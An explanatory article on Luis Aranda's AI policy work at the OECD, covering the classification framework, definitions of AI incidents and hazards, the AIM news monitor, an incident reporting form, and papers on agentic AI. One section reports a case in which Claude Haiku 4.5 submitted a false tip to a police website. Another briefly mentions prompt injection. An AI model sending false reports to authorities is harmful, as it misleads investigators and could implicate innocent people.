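# Luis Aranda: career as an artificial intelligence policy analyst at the OECD

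## Education, earlier jobs and first years at the OECD, 2017 to 2022

Luis Aranda is an economist and former engineer who works on artificial intelligence policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries based in Paris. He joined in 2017, two years before its members agreed on principles for AI, and has since co-written OECD papers that define terms such as "AI incident" and "AI agent". Governments borrow such definitions because they need shared terms to count accidents or compare their rules with those of other countries. Few people outside the field know who drafts them, since most OECD reports list the organisation as author and name individual contributors only in the acknowledgements.

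Details of his education and earlier career come from his official OECD profile, *Luis Aranda*. He holds a bachelor's degree in engineering, a master's in applied mathematics and a PhD in economics. He worked as an engineer for Grupo Bimbo, a Mexican bakery company, and for the United Nations. At Microsoft he was a strategist and business programme manager, working on executive-level strategy, operations and growth projects. The profile gives no dates for these jobs and names no universities. A speaker page on the OECD's events site, also titled *Luis Aranda*, repeats the profile word for word, so it does not independently confirm it. *Contextualizing the Homo Economicus* (2014), a doctoral thesis in economics at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, bears the name Luis Aranda, but it is unconfirmed whether the analyst wrote it.

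### How an OECD report comes about

In these years Aranda worked in the Digital Economy Policy Division of the OECD's secretariat, its permanent staff. The division was part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, which handles AI policy. The OECD cannot pass laws, and its best-known AI text, the *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, is not binding. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of its ten principles address the people and companies that build or run AI systems, and the other five address governments.

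In early 2020 the secretariat launched OECD.AI, its AI Policy Observatory, a website of policy data, analysis and tools. The site also hosts the AI Wonk, a blog whose signed posts carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. At about the same time the OECD set up a network of outside specialists and officials, with a working group for each topic. These expert groups give advice, but government delegates approve the reports in committees and working parties.

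The OECD has used the acronym AIGO for two different bodies. Up to 2019 it meant an expert group from governments, business, labour and civil society, whose task was to scope the AI principles. The World Government Summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD* announced the group's last meeting. The OECD later gave the name to a working party of government delegates. This working party discusses and reviews the secretariat's AI reports, but the Committee on Digital Economy Policy reviewed those of 2019 to 2022.

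Aranda helped to draft the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. According to the OECD (2022), the work began in February 2020 with an expert group that grew to more than 60 people. Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic chaired the group. Karine Perset, an OECD colleague who has often written with Aranda, led the drafting. The secretariat released a preliminary version for public consultation in June 2021 and then revised it significantly. The committee's delegates approved the text by written procedure on 13 January 2022, and the OECD published it on 22 February (OECD, 2022).

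By then, many people had worked on the text. Delegates contribute to reports as well as approving them, and for an earlier book on AI they sent comments and amendments. Readers therefore cannot assume that a given sentence in a published report reflects the view of the person who first drafted it. Library records don't identify individual contributions either. The economics catalogue IDEAS, for example, credits the 2022 classification framework only to the OECD. Aranda's part has to be established from the acknowledgements, where the OECD usually distinguishes between those who led, drafted, supervised and commented on the work.

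*Tools for Trustworthy AI*, an OECD paper from 2021, sets out a way to compare software, guidelines and training materials that help developers follow the AI principles. Its annex lists Aranda as one of nine secretariat staff attached to the expert group. The paper has no acknowledgements and credits nobody with the drafting, so it does not count here as his work. Between meetings, the group's members carried out 254 reviews of 75 survey submissions, and none of them could review a use case from their own organisation.

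### Core author of *Artificial Intelligence in Society*

When Aranda arrived, the OECD's AI work consisted mostly of events. It had held a technology foresight forum on AI in November 2016, and it held a conference on AI policy in October 2017. A year later the programme was much larger. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides for a network of parliamentarians, listed three projects under way: an analytical report, a policy observatory and a set of principles. The line about turning the principles into a formal OECD recommendation still ended in a question mark, but ministers adopted the recommendation seven months later.

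The analytical report became a book, *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019). It covers how AI works, its economics, its uses in different sectors, the policy questions it raises, and what governments and other bodies were doing about them. Its acknowledgements list Perset, Nishigata and Aranda, all of the Digital Economy Policy Division, as core authors. Perset also edited and co-ordinated the book. Seven more people researched and drafted parts of it, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard University and the members of the original AIGO also contributed. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications supported the project.

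The clearest credit from Aranda's first years at the OECD is in the acknowledgements of *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, which name him as one of the book's three main writers. He had been at the organisation for about two years by then. The acknowledgements do not specify who wrote which chapters, so the page alone does not show which arguments or figures were his. The OECD's *Corrigendum Artificial Intelligence in Society* records the addition of four names to the acknowledgements but does not list them.

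Aranda's profile also has a four-minute video, dated 12 February 2021, on OECD.AI's live data about AI jobs and skills. Germany was then funding a larger, related OECD programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills (AI-WIPS). The OECD (2021) described the programme as an effort to measure the spread of AI and its impact on training needs and the labour market. The OECD launched the classification framework, which was a contribution to AI-WIPS, at the programme's conference in February 2022.

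### What the OECD counts as an AI system

The framework for classifying AI systems takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 work. It defines one as a machine-based system that can influence its environment by producing recommendations, predictions or other outcomes for a given set of objectives. Such a system uses data from machines, people or both to perceive an environment, abstracts what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to formulate options for outcomes. Systems differ in how much autonomy they have. The wording was not quite settled, since "decisions" replaces "other outcomes" in the launch slides, the OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022).

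A bank's credit-scoring system, one of the framework's own examples, fits the account. The environment is the people who are granted or refused loans. The system takes in records of past and current repayments, together with rules that people have written, and turns these into a statistical model of who repays. It uses the model to produce a score and recommend granting or refusing the loan.

In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its environment. Inference is central to the new definition, which also lists content among the possible outputs and so clearly covers text and image generators. The OECD's reports from 2019 to 2022 are based on the older definition.

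### The classification framework

Aranda's credit on the framework is narrower than on the 2019 book. The OECD names ten people who researched and drafted "key sections": Aranda, Louise Hatem and Nobuhisa Nishigata from the secretariat, four outside experts, and the three chairs. Secretariat staff therefore do not always do the drafting alone. Again, the OECD does not say who worked on which chapter.

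In practice the framework is a long questionnaire. A policy maker answers questions about one AI system in one setting under five headings, which the OECD calls dimensions. Each answer indicates which AI principles are most at stake, but the questionnaire doesn't produce a score. If a system affects people's rights, for example, transparency and accountability need more attention. The OECD also distinguishes AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field", after it. Questions about data, model and task apply to both, while those about the people affected and the economic setting apply only to systems in use.

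*People and planet* comes first. According to the OECD's *What do AI systems and cows have in common?*, Grobelnik said at the launch that it had a central place because most contributors to the public consultation had asked for it. Its questions concern who uses the system, whom it affects, whether those people can opt out or challenge the result, and what it may do to their rights and well-being. In the credit-scoring case, the users are bank employees, whom the expert group classed as amateurs. The loan applicant is an affected stakeholder and cannot opt out. The group saw possible effects on equality and non-discrimination, the right to property, and economic and social rights. European data protection law is directly relevant to such a case because it gives people a right, in some circumstances, not to be subject to automated decisions.

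Under *economic context*, the framework covers the sector, the business function, the scale of deployment, the maturity of the technology, and whether a breakdown would disrupt essential services. The credit scorer is a for-profit system in finance, used for sales and customer service. It is broadly deployed, and its technology is fully mature. The experts also judged it critical, which is enough to distinguish it from, say, a film recommender built with much the same statistics.

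*Data and input* covers where the information comes from, who or what collects it, whether it identifies people, and how often it changes. At the launch, Murdick compared AI systems to livestock, with data as the feed and outputs as the milk and wool. The credit scorer uses rules from experts, personal details from applicants, payments observed by the system, and scores derived from earlier data. Some of this data never changes, some changes occasionally (salary), and some arrives in real time (daily payments). All of it is tied to identified individuals. The experts' example of unchanging data is gender, an input that would prompt a regulator to ask about discrimination. The framework records that gender is used but does not cover whether its use is legal.

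The questions about the *AI model* are more technical. They cover whether the model follows rules written by people, statistics drawn from data, or both, whether it keeps changing once in use, and whether users can find out how it reaches its results. The credit scorer is a hybrid that learns from data with human knowledge added. It continues to evolve as it processes new data, so a model that a supervisor approves in January may be somewhat different by December. The experts wrote only that explainability depends on the context.

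*Task and output* covers what the system does and how independently it acts. The OECD separates four levels of autonomy. At the high level no human is involved, at the medium level a human can stop an action, at the low level a human must agree to it, and at the lowest, no autonomy, a human must carry it out. The experts rated the credit scorer as having low autonomy and listed its tasks as forecasting and reasoning. They added that standards exist for evaluating its output.

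A few entries in this worked example are hard to defend. The experts put a credit scorer under "human language technologies" and answered "yes" when asked whether it consists of one model or several. These are small slips, but the experts designed the questionnaire themselves, and a ministry official filling it in alone would find it harder.

During the 2021 consultation, the OECD asked the public to classify seven sample systems. It received more than 850 surveys, of which 151 were complete. Respondents agreed most often on whether personal data identified anyone (85% on average) and least often on whether the data were of good quality and fit for purpose (52%). They did better on people and economic setting than on technical matters, and better on specific applications than on general ones such as voice assistants. As a result, the OECD reworded several questions and marked some criteria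 as usable only "where objective and consistent information is available".

That fixed only part of the problem. Twenty-six respondents classified the credit-scoring system, and their agreement fell in the lowest band on how autonomous it is and whether its failure would disrupt essential services, two questions that matter a good deal to regulators. Across all seven systems, average agreement on autonomy was 56%, yet autonomy stayed among the unmarked, basic criteria. The figures are rough because there were so few respondents, and some of the disagreement may come from the limited information an online survey gives about each system. Still, two officials could classify the same credit-scoring system in good faith and disagree about how much human control it leaves.

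The framework has a second limit, which the OECD acknowledged. It works much less well for a general-purpose system than for a particular application in a particular place. The experts classified GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, but noted that most of its functionality would depend on the final use. That was reasonable in February 2022, but the gap became more serious after ChatGPT appeared that November and one model began to serve millions of people for unrelated purposes. The framework also doesn't cover how a company governs its systems or what it does to reduce their risks, which the OECD assigned to a separate stream of work.

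By the time it was published, two British health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and the care institute NICE, were nonetheless adapting it to help decide which technologies to assess first. The OECD planned to use it as the basis for a risk assessment tool and a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) lists it first in a survey of taxonomies developed around collections of AI incidents.

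## Defining, monitoring and reporting AI incidents, 2022 to 2026

The OECD had planned to use its classification framework as the basis for a common system for reporting AI incidents. Aranda was a lead drafter of the three papers that came out of that plan, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The papers resulted in a distinction between an AI incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, and an AI hazard, in which it could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet.

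### Workshops and a stocktaking report

The expert group on classification began discussing risk and incidents in 2020 and started work on a definition in 2022. In March 2022 the OECD discussed a global incident tracker with companies in Singapore, including Google, Microsoft and several banks. From July to October, participants in informal workshops discussed a "strawman", a rough definition put forward for criticism. They came from bodies such as the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI harms.

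*Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) contains notes from these discussions. Participants warned that the causal chain behind an incident may be hard to prove. They doubted that people would ever agree on a short definition of "harm" and suggested a process for judging it case by case. They wanted human rights violations to count, but some cautioned that tangible harm is hard to demonstrate in such cases. They expected most reports to come from the people harmed, since companies want to protect their reputations.

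In November 2022 the secretariat presented a working definition to AIGO, the working party of government delegates. It covered events in which the development or use of an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. A later draft added the word "allegedly" in square brackets. The 2024 definition omits the word, although the OECD's monitor relies on news reports, many of which describe allegations.

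The OECD set up a separate expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. Its co-chairs were Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of NIST, Mark Latonero of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Marko Grobelnik, who had co-chaired the classification group.

The foreword to the stocktaking report lists Perset, Aranda, Orsolya Dobe and Valéria Silva as its writers. The acknowledgements credit Aranda and Dobe with leading the development and drafting, and Silva and Kevin Paeth with contributions. This is a stronger credit for Aranda than the one on the classification framework, which he shared with nine others.

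Most of the report compares vocabulary from fields such as aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and cybersecurity, which use the same words with different meanings. The International Electrotechnical Commission calls an incident an accident if it causes harm and a near miss if it doesn't. US and EU aviation rules define an incident as an occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect safety. Some events that the OECD now calls incidents would therefore be accidents under aviation rules.

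Perset and colleagues left the definition for later. They listed eleven dimensions of harm, including type, severity, geographic scale and reversibility, but did not choose which ones a definition should cover or set thresholds for severity. They noted that terms such as "serious" are vague without numbers, but that a threshold in US dollars would be arbitrary and difficult to compare across countries.

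### The 2024 definitions

Seven months later, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, each still headed "draft". The foreword and the acknowledgements both name them as the writers. They drew on the stocktaking of more than 30 frameworks, discussions with AIGO and the expert group, and the text of the EU's AI Act, which was then close to adoption.

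Under their definition, an AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events. The development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems must lead to harm, "directly or indirectly". Use includes misuse, so a fraudster's deepfake counts even if the software worked exactly as its makers intended. Development counts as well, because training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright before anyone uses the model. The harm must be of at least one of four kinds:

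- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections and the financial system;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights (hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation belong here);
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation treated as harm to property.

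The definition of an AI hazard covers the same kinds of event and harm as that of an AI incident, but the harm "could plausibly" follow. Perset and Aranda attach no probability to "plausibly", and they also count flaws in a system's design, training or operating context as hazards. They define serious hazards and serious incidents as well, and call a serious incident an AI disaster if it may exceed a community's capacity to cope.

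The expert group used a self-driving car as an example. A car model on sale with known defects is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at a junction and hits someone, that is an incident. If it fails to stop but hits nobody, the 2022 drafts classed the event as a near miss, a separate category. The experts later moved near misses into hazards because they saw no objective way to determine how close an event had come to causing harm.

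That decision remains contested. The AI Incident Database collects both harms and near harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. The argument for including them is that investigators can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, without anyone being harmed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also counted events that "might have led" to serious harm as serious incidents, but the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 did not.

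The OECD's distinction is easier to apply because an official only has to determine whether harm occurred. But it puts the car that ran the junction in the same category as the car that is merely defective, even though only the first has failed on the road.

Perset and Aranda wrote that the seriousness of an incident depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. This flexibility probably helped governments agree on the text, but it also means that two countries could use the same definition and still report very different numbers of serious incidents.

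Aranda and Perset argued for their approach in a post on the AI Wonk on 17 May 2024. According to the OECD's summary of the post, complete and accurate definitions of incidents and hazards should capture all aspects of harm. The 2024 paper comes close to that aim by covering almost any type of harm. The drawback is that its definition excludes very little by type and sets no minimum amount of harm.

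### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A case from July 2026 tests the distinction between an incident and a hazard. This is an independent application of the 2024 definitions, not an OECD classification. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

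An AI system sent the message, so the event and the causal link are clear, but harm is harder to establish. Policing may well count as a critical function, but a single tip marked as spam hardly disrupts it. A false accusation can harm someone's rights by damaging their reputation, but only if the tip named a person and somebody believed it. The best argument for calling the case an incident is that it wasted police time, which costs money, and the definition sets no minimum loss. But on that reading, almost any junk message written with AI would be an incident.

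"Hazard" is the better label. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have questioned an innocent person or neglected a real lead. The case would have been harder to classify under the 2022 drafts, which defined a near miss as harm prevented by circumstances rather than by a safety measure. A spam check is arguably a safety measure. Perset and Aranda's 2024 wording avoids that question. The label would change to "incident" if it emerged that the police had questioned someone because of the tip.

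### How AIM turns news into entries

The OECD released a test version of AIM, then called the AI Incidents Monitor ("Hazards" was added to the name later), in the same week as the stocktaking report. The OECD wanted to give policy makers evidence and to check whether the definitions worked with real cases.

In November 2024, the OECD replaced the method's older machine-learning techniques with language models. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". AIM takes only the events tagged with AI concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, uses a summary of each event to filter out those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest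 into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

Next, the models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o first labels an event an incident but two of its three articles are labelled hazards, the event is reclassified as a hazard. For an event like the Philadelphia tip, the result could depend on whether most journalists wrote about a harm done or a risk narrowly avoided.

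A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. It works from three articles, chosen from different outlets by each outlet's rank in its country. The software also compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing entries so that o3-mini can merge duplicates. AIM collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events, so a story that returns to the news months later, for example when a trial begins, may be counted twice.

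Automation makes it possible to cover the world's press every day, but the labels can be inconsistent. One entry from December 2025, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), is based on an article about a year of deepfakes, whose volume had grown by nearly 900%. The definition of an incident allows for a "series of events", but the total number of entries is a poor measure of harm when a year of deepfakes and a single scam each count as one.

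The OECD's account of the method gives no error rate for the labels. It puts the monitor's output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The lower figure fits better with the 2025 average of about 330 a month reported in *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a trade-press article in the Anti-Corruption Report.

The OECD says that it does not verify the news reports, warns of errors and omissions, and accepts that press coverage probably captures only a subset of incidents. It also says that entries do not represent its official views. It describes AIM as the work of the expert group, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and names no individuals. Aranda co-wrote the definitions that the monitor applies, but he is not publicly credited with designing or building it.

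### The 2025 reporting framework

A monitor based on news misses incidents that journalists do not cover. The third paper, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), therefore sets out what a government, a company or a member of the public should enter when reporting an incident directly. According to its acknowledgements, Perset, Aranda and Rispal led its development and drafting. Delegates to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), by then integrated with the OECD's AI work, approved the paper in December 2024, and the OECD published it in February 2025.

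The drafters started with four sources: the classification framework, the AI Incident Database, AIM, and the OECD's portal on product recalls. These contained 88 criteria for describing a system, an incident or a faulty product. The drafters kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others that they judged essential, for a total of 29.

The reduction cut technical detail the most. Criteria on the AI model fell from 15 to three, and those on data from ten to one. The shorter form is quicker to fill in, especially for people outside the company that built the system, but less useful to an engineer who wants to know why a system failed. Perset and colleagues acknowledged that authorities may need further guidelines to collect information on causes and mitigation from those with privileged access.

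Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. They are a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. For the link, the form offers six categories, and a reporter can choose more than one:

| Link to the incident | Example, condensed from the paper |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
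| Contributing factor | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | A fraud detector misses suspicious transactions |
| Overreliance or intentional misuse | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool |
| Human error | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with the law | A system breaches data protection rules |

The categories partly clarify the phrase "directly or indirectly" in the 2024 definition. The first three are direct links and the others are indirect. The categories can overlap, as when flawed training data causes a car to misread a signal, and the list is not meant to be exhaustive.

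Rispal, Aranda, John Leo Tarver and Perset promoted the framework in an OECD post, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, on 4 March 2025. They argued that policy makers who understand where incidents come from have a better chance of preventing future ones, and that a shared format would let countries learn from each other's cases. Their opening example was a woman who lost 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to pose as the actor Brad Pitt.

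That case would go on the framework's form as intentional misuse, with economic and psychological harm. The reporter would have to choose between "incident" and "serious incident" without a threshold to go by. The victim could leave out the AI system's name, its developer, the date and the country, since all four fields are optional.

Making the developer's name optional has a good reason behind it. Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the cases in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown developer. If the name were required, many victims of fraud would be unable to file a report. But one purpose of the framework is to identify high-risk systems, and reports that don't name a system do little to help with that.

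Near misses also remain hard to find, because the severity field offers only hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". A researcher would have to read the descriptions one by one. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the form and hoped to try it out through open submissions to AIM. According to the OECD's methodology page, the submission process is still in development.

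### Counting incidents

AIM lists about 19,660 incidents and hazards. That total depends on how much AI is in use and how interested the press is in the subject, as well as on how often harm occurs, so it does not by itself measure how dangerous AI has become. Reports in another database, the AI Incident Database, grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor there, told Booth that growing media scrutiny partly explains the rise, though he still considers news one of the best public sources.

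The OECD's accounts of the trend in AI incidents differ. Its topic page, *AI Incidents*, describes an "exponential increase" but also says that incidents in the media are probably a small subset of the total. The AIM website describes incidents as falling as a share of all AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a talk on the monitor at an AI conference in Singapore in January 2026, reported that the share was stable and the absolute number was rising. The conference's public listing gives no speaker, so the talk cannot be credited to Aranda.

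These statements can all be true of different periods. Dividing by the volume of AI news corrects for the press writing more about AI in general, but the resulting share also falls when newspapers run more stories about product launches or stock prices, even if just as many people are being hurt. Nor does it measure the risk per use, which would require figures on how often people use each kind of system, much as aviation authorities compare accidents with the number of flights.

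The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some shares grow, some rise and fall, and others decline.

A theme's share of reports can fall without the underlying problem shrinking. If privacy accounted for 30 of 100 reports one month and 45 of 200 a year later, its share would fall from 30% to 22.5% while the number of reports rose by half. The OECD presents the paper as an analysis of media-reported incidents, as does its title. The catalogue EconPapers lists the OECD as the sole author, and Aranda's part in the paper is unconfirmed.

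## AI agents, data on chatbot use and his present role, 2025 to 2026

Aranda's part is easier to establish in another paper that the OECD published in February 2026. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* covers AI agents, which are programs that act as well as answer, for example by booking a flight or changing files on a computer. Companies were selling many kinds of software as "AI agents" or "agentic AI", often as if the two terms meant the same thing. Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, a colleague in his division, prepared the paper, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. The OECD's catalogue entry names only the organisation, as usual.

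### From an expert meeting to a paper

The project started in the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. The group's co-chairs were Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. Aranda opened the group's online meeting on 17 March 2025. At the meeting, Rossi proposed taking stock of existing definitions of agentic AI and finding examples of its use (OECD, 2025). Each task led to a paper that Aranda co-wrote.

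The experts disagreed about substance as well as wording. Some thought that AI systems had always shown agency, because they pursue objectives, and that only the ways they could act, such as sending emails, were new. One doubted that "agentic AI" was a coherent category, because engineers build these systems in such different ways. If that expert is right, a collection of definitions can show how people use the term but not that they are all talking about the same thing. The summary does not name the experts who commented, so readers cannot tell from it what Aranda thought.

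A new expert group on agentic AI then worked with the secretariat and GPAI's Tokyo centre, according to *Agentic AI Project* by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts the centre. The project team presented a draft to GPAI's members in November 2025. More than 190 experts attended a workshop that month, and 16 national delegations gave input, as did business and civil society groups.

### Sorting 18 definitions

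Aranda and Sugimoto compared definitions from 18 sources with each element of the OECD's definition of an AI system: objectives, outputs, autonomy, influence on the environment, adaptiveness, inference, and data or input. A hypothetical definition such as "software that pursues a user's goals by taking actions on its own" would cover objectives, outputs and autonomy, but not data or adaptiveness.

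All 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are usually actions. Autonomy is also among the most common elements. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness come up often, and many sources only imply inference. Data or input is the rarest element, mentioned in four sources.

The method lets a government that already uses the OECD's definition of an AI system add the new terms without rewriting it. But the elements come from a definition written for AI in general, so the comparison has no separate category for features specific to agents, such as communication with other agents, which experts had stressed at the March 2025 meeting. Counting how often an element appears also doesn't measure its importance. Most authors probably left out data because they took it for granted, but a privacy regulator would want to know early on what an agent can read.

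### One agent or several

From this comparison Aranda and Sugimoto drew two descriptions. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs and contexts. Agentic AI "generally" means a system of several co-ordinated agents that split up tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods. PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), an article on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces part of their comparison:

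| | AI agent | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Simpler and narrower, over a short period | Complex, with tasks split and delegated, over a long period |
| Autonomy | Relies more on step-by-step instructions and close supervision | More autonomous and flexible, and may find tools by itself |
| Reasoning | By a single agent | Spread across co-ordinated agents |
| Environment | Less complex and mostly digital | More open and harder to predict |

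The rows can classify the same system differently. A single coding agent that works unsupervised for many hours on an open-ended problem is an "AI agent" by the number of agents but "agentic AI" by its goals and supervision. The reverse is true of five co-ordinated agents that only sort invoices under close supervision. The word "generally" allows for such cases, but an official writing a rule for agentic AI would have to decide which row matters most. For most safety purposes, supervision is a better criterion than the number of agents.

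Aranda and Sugimoto also separate autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, as a thermostat does. A thermostat lacks agency, which also requires the ability to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt its strategy.

They use the same four levels of autonomy as the OECD's 2022 classification framework: none, low, medium and high. An agent that handles suppliers' invoices, for example, has low autonomy if an employee must approve each payment, and medium autonomy if it pays unless an employee steps in. The scale works well for a single action, but the same agent might read invoices with high autonomy and pay them with low autonomy, so one label for the whole system would hide the difference. The OECD's 2021 consultation had also shown that people often disagree about how autonomous a given system is.

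The paper also describes agentic AI as "socio-technical", meaning that it works among people, institutions and other agents. Aranda and Sugimoto cite the researchers Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum, who think the real benefit of such systems would come from taking part in a social context, not simply from following goals. On this view, an agent needs to negotiate, co-ordinate and respect social norms. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough, because two agents that behave well alone may still work badly together.

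### How many developers use agents

The figures on uptake come mainly from the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The survey received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. About half the respondents used AI agents or planned to, and 38% had no plans to. The rest used AI only as a copilot or to complete code.

"About half" overstates how common agents were. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about 31% of developers used them at least once a month, so many of the others in that half only intended to start. Stack Overflow also asked about software that operates with minimal or no direct human intervention. That is closer to what Aranda and Sugimoto call agentic AI than to what they call an AI agent, so the survey cannot show how common either one is.

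Among respondents, 57.1% strongly agreed that they were concerned about accuracy, and another 29.8% somewhat agreed. For the security and privacy of data, the figures were 56.1% and 25.3%. Attitudes have since softened: in a shorter survey in May 2026, reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier and 44% that security was. These were still the top two concerns.

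Aranda and Sugimoto also cite a 920% rise, from early 2023 to mid-2025, in GitHub projects that use agent frameworks such as AutoGPT. The figure comes from SuperAGI, a company that makes agent software. The rise started from a low base, because the first of these frameworks had only just appeared in early 2023.

On 3 March 2026, Aranda and Sugimoto published *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI Wonk post about the paper, with Rossi, Vincent Corruble and Sara Rendtorff-Smith, the new head of their division. The five argued that the two terms are not interchangeable, that agentic AI is socio-technical, and that uptake is growing despite gaps in security and privacy. They warned that "adoption should not be confused with maturity". They also wanted governments to have ways to classify systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, and better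 data on how organisations use agents. Under the blog's usual disclaimer, these opinions are their own, although much of the post restates the paper.

### Interviews with 25 organisations

The second paper, the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), supplied some of that evidence. Published on 16 September, it reports findings from interviews with people who build, use or regulate such systems. The OECD's website again lists only the organisation as author, but PyTorchKR names Merve Hickok and Rentaro Iida of GPAI's Tokyo centre, and Aranda and Sugimoto of the OECD.

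The team contacted 74 organisations and interviewed the 25 that agreed in time. It chose candidates for their contribution to agentic AI and their relevance to industry, and sought variety in region, size and type. The semi-structured interviews covered technical design, setting, perceived benefits and risks, and internal rules.

Nineteen of the 25 were private companies. Nine of the 25 were Japanese, including Fujitsu, Rakuten and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which had also supported the OECD's 2019 book on AI. Four were American: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. The Tokyo centre's role is a likely reason for the large Japanese share, though the paper does not give one.

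None of the 25 reported deploying agents with unrestricted autonomy. They usually limited an agent's tasks and required a person to approve anything irreversible, such as a payment or the deletion of data. Rendtorff-Smith and Yuko Harayama, secretary general of the Tokyo centre in 2025, added some detail in *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, an AI Wonk post of 24 September that Aranda did not sign. They wrote that organisations mostly used agents where the task had a clear structure, someone could check the result, and mistakes had minor consequences or could be reversed.

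Software development was among the most common uses, and interviewees also often mentioned cybersecurity. In one customer support arrangement, an agent analyses a question, searches internal documents and drafts a reply, which an employee then corrects and sends. The paper calls this "human-on-the-loop", a term that usually means a person watches and can step in. The closely related OECD paper from February describes human control differently. On its scale, the agent has low autonomy at most, because no reply goes out until a person sends it.

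The interviewees also described obstacles. They lacked good tools for evaluating agents, and they worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. It was often unclear who would be responsible when agents from different organisations worked together. Agents also performed worse in languages other than English. They could cost more to run in those languages too, because language models split text in many of them into more units and providers commonly charge by the unit.

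A ministry considering approval steps for its own agents can use a sample like this to learn that a practice exists and how the people responsible for it explain it. The sample can't show how common the practice is. The team interviewed only organisations that already worked on or with agentic AI, two-thirds of those contacted did not take part, and nobody independently checked the answers. A company with lax controls had good reason to decline the interview or to describe its controls generously. Even in a random sample of 25, finding no case of unrestricted autonomy would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 11%.

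The paper acknowledges most of these limits and presents its results as illustrations. It also notes that the technology changes quickly, so the interviews capture one moment. The finding on autonomy is the most likely to reach headlines, but the sample supports it less well as a general claim than it supports the other findings.

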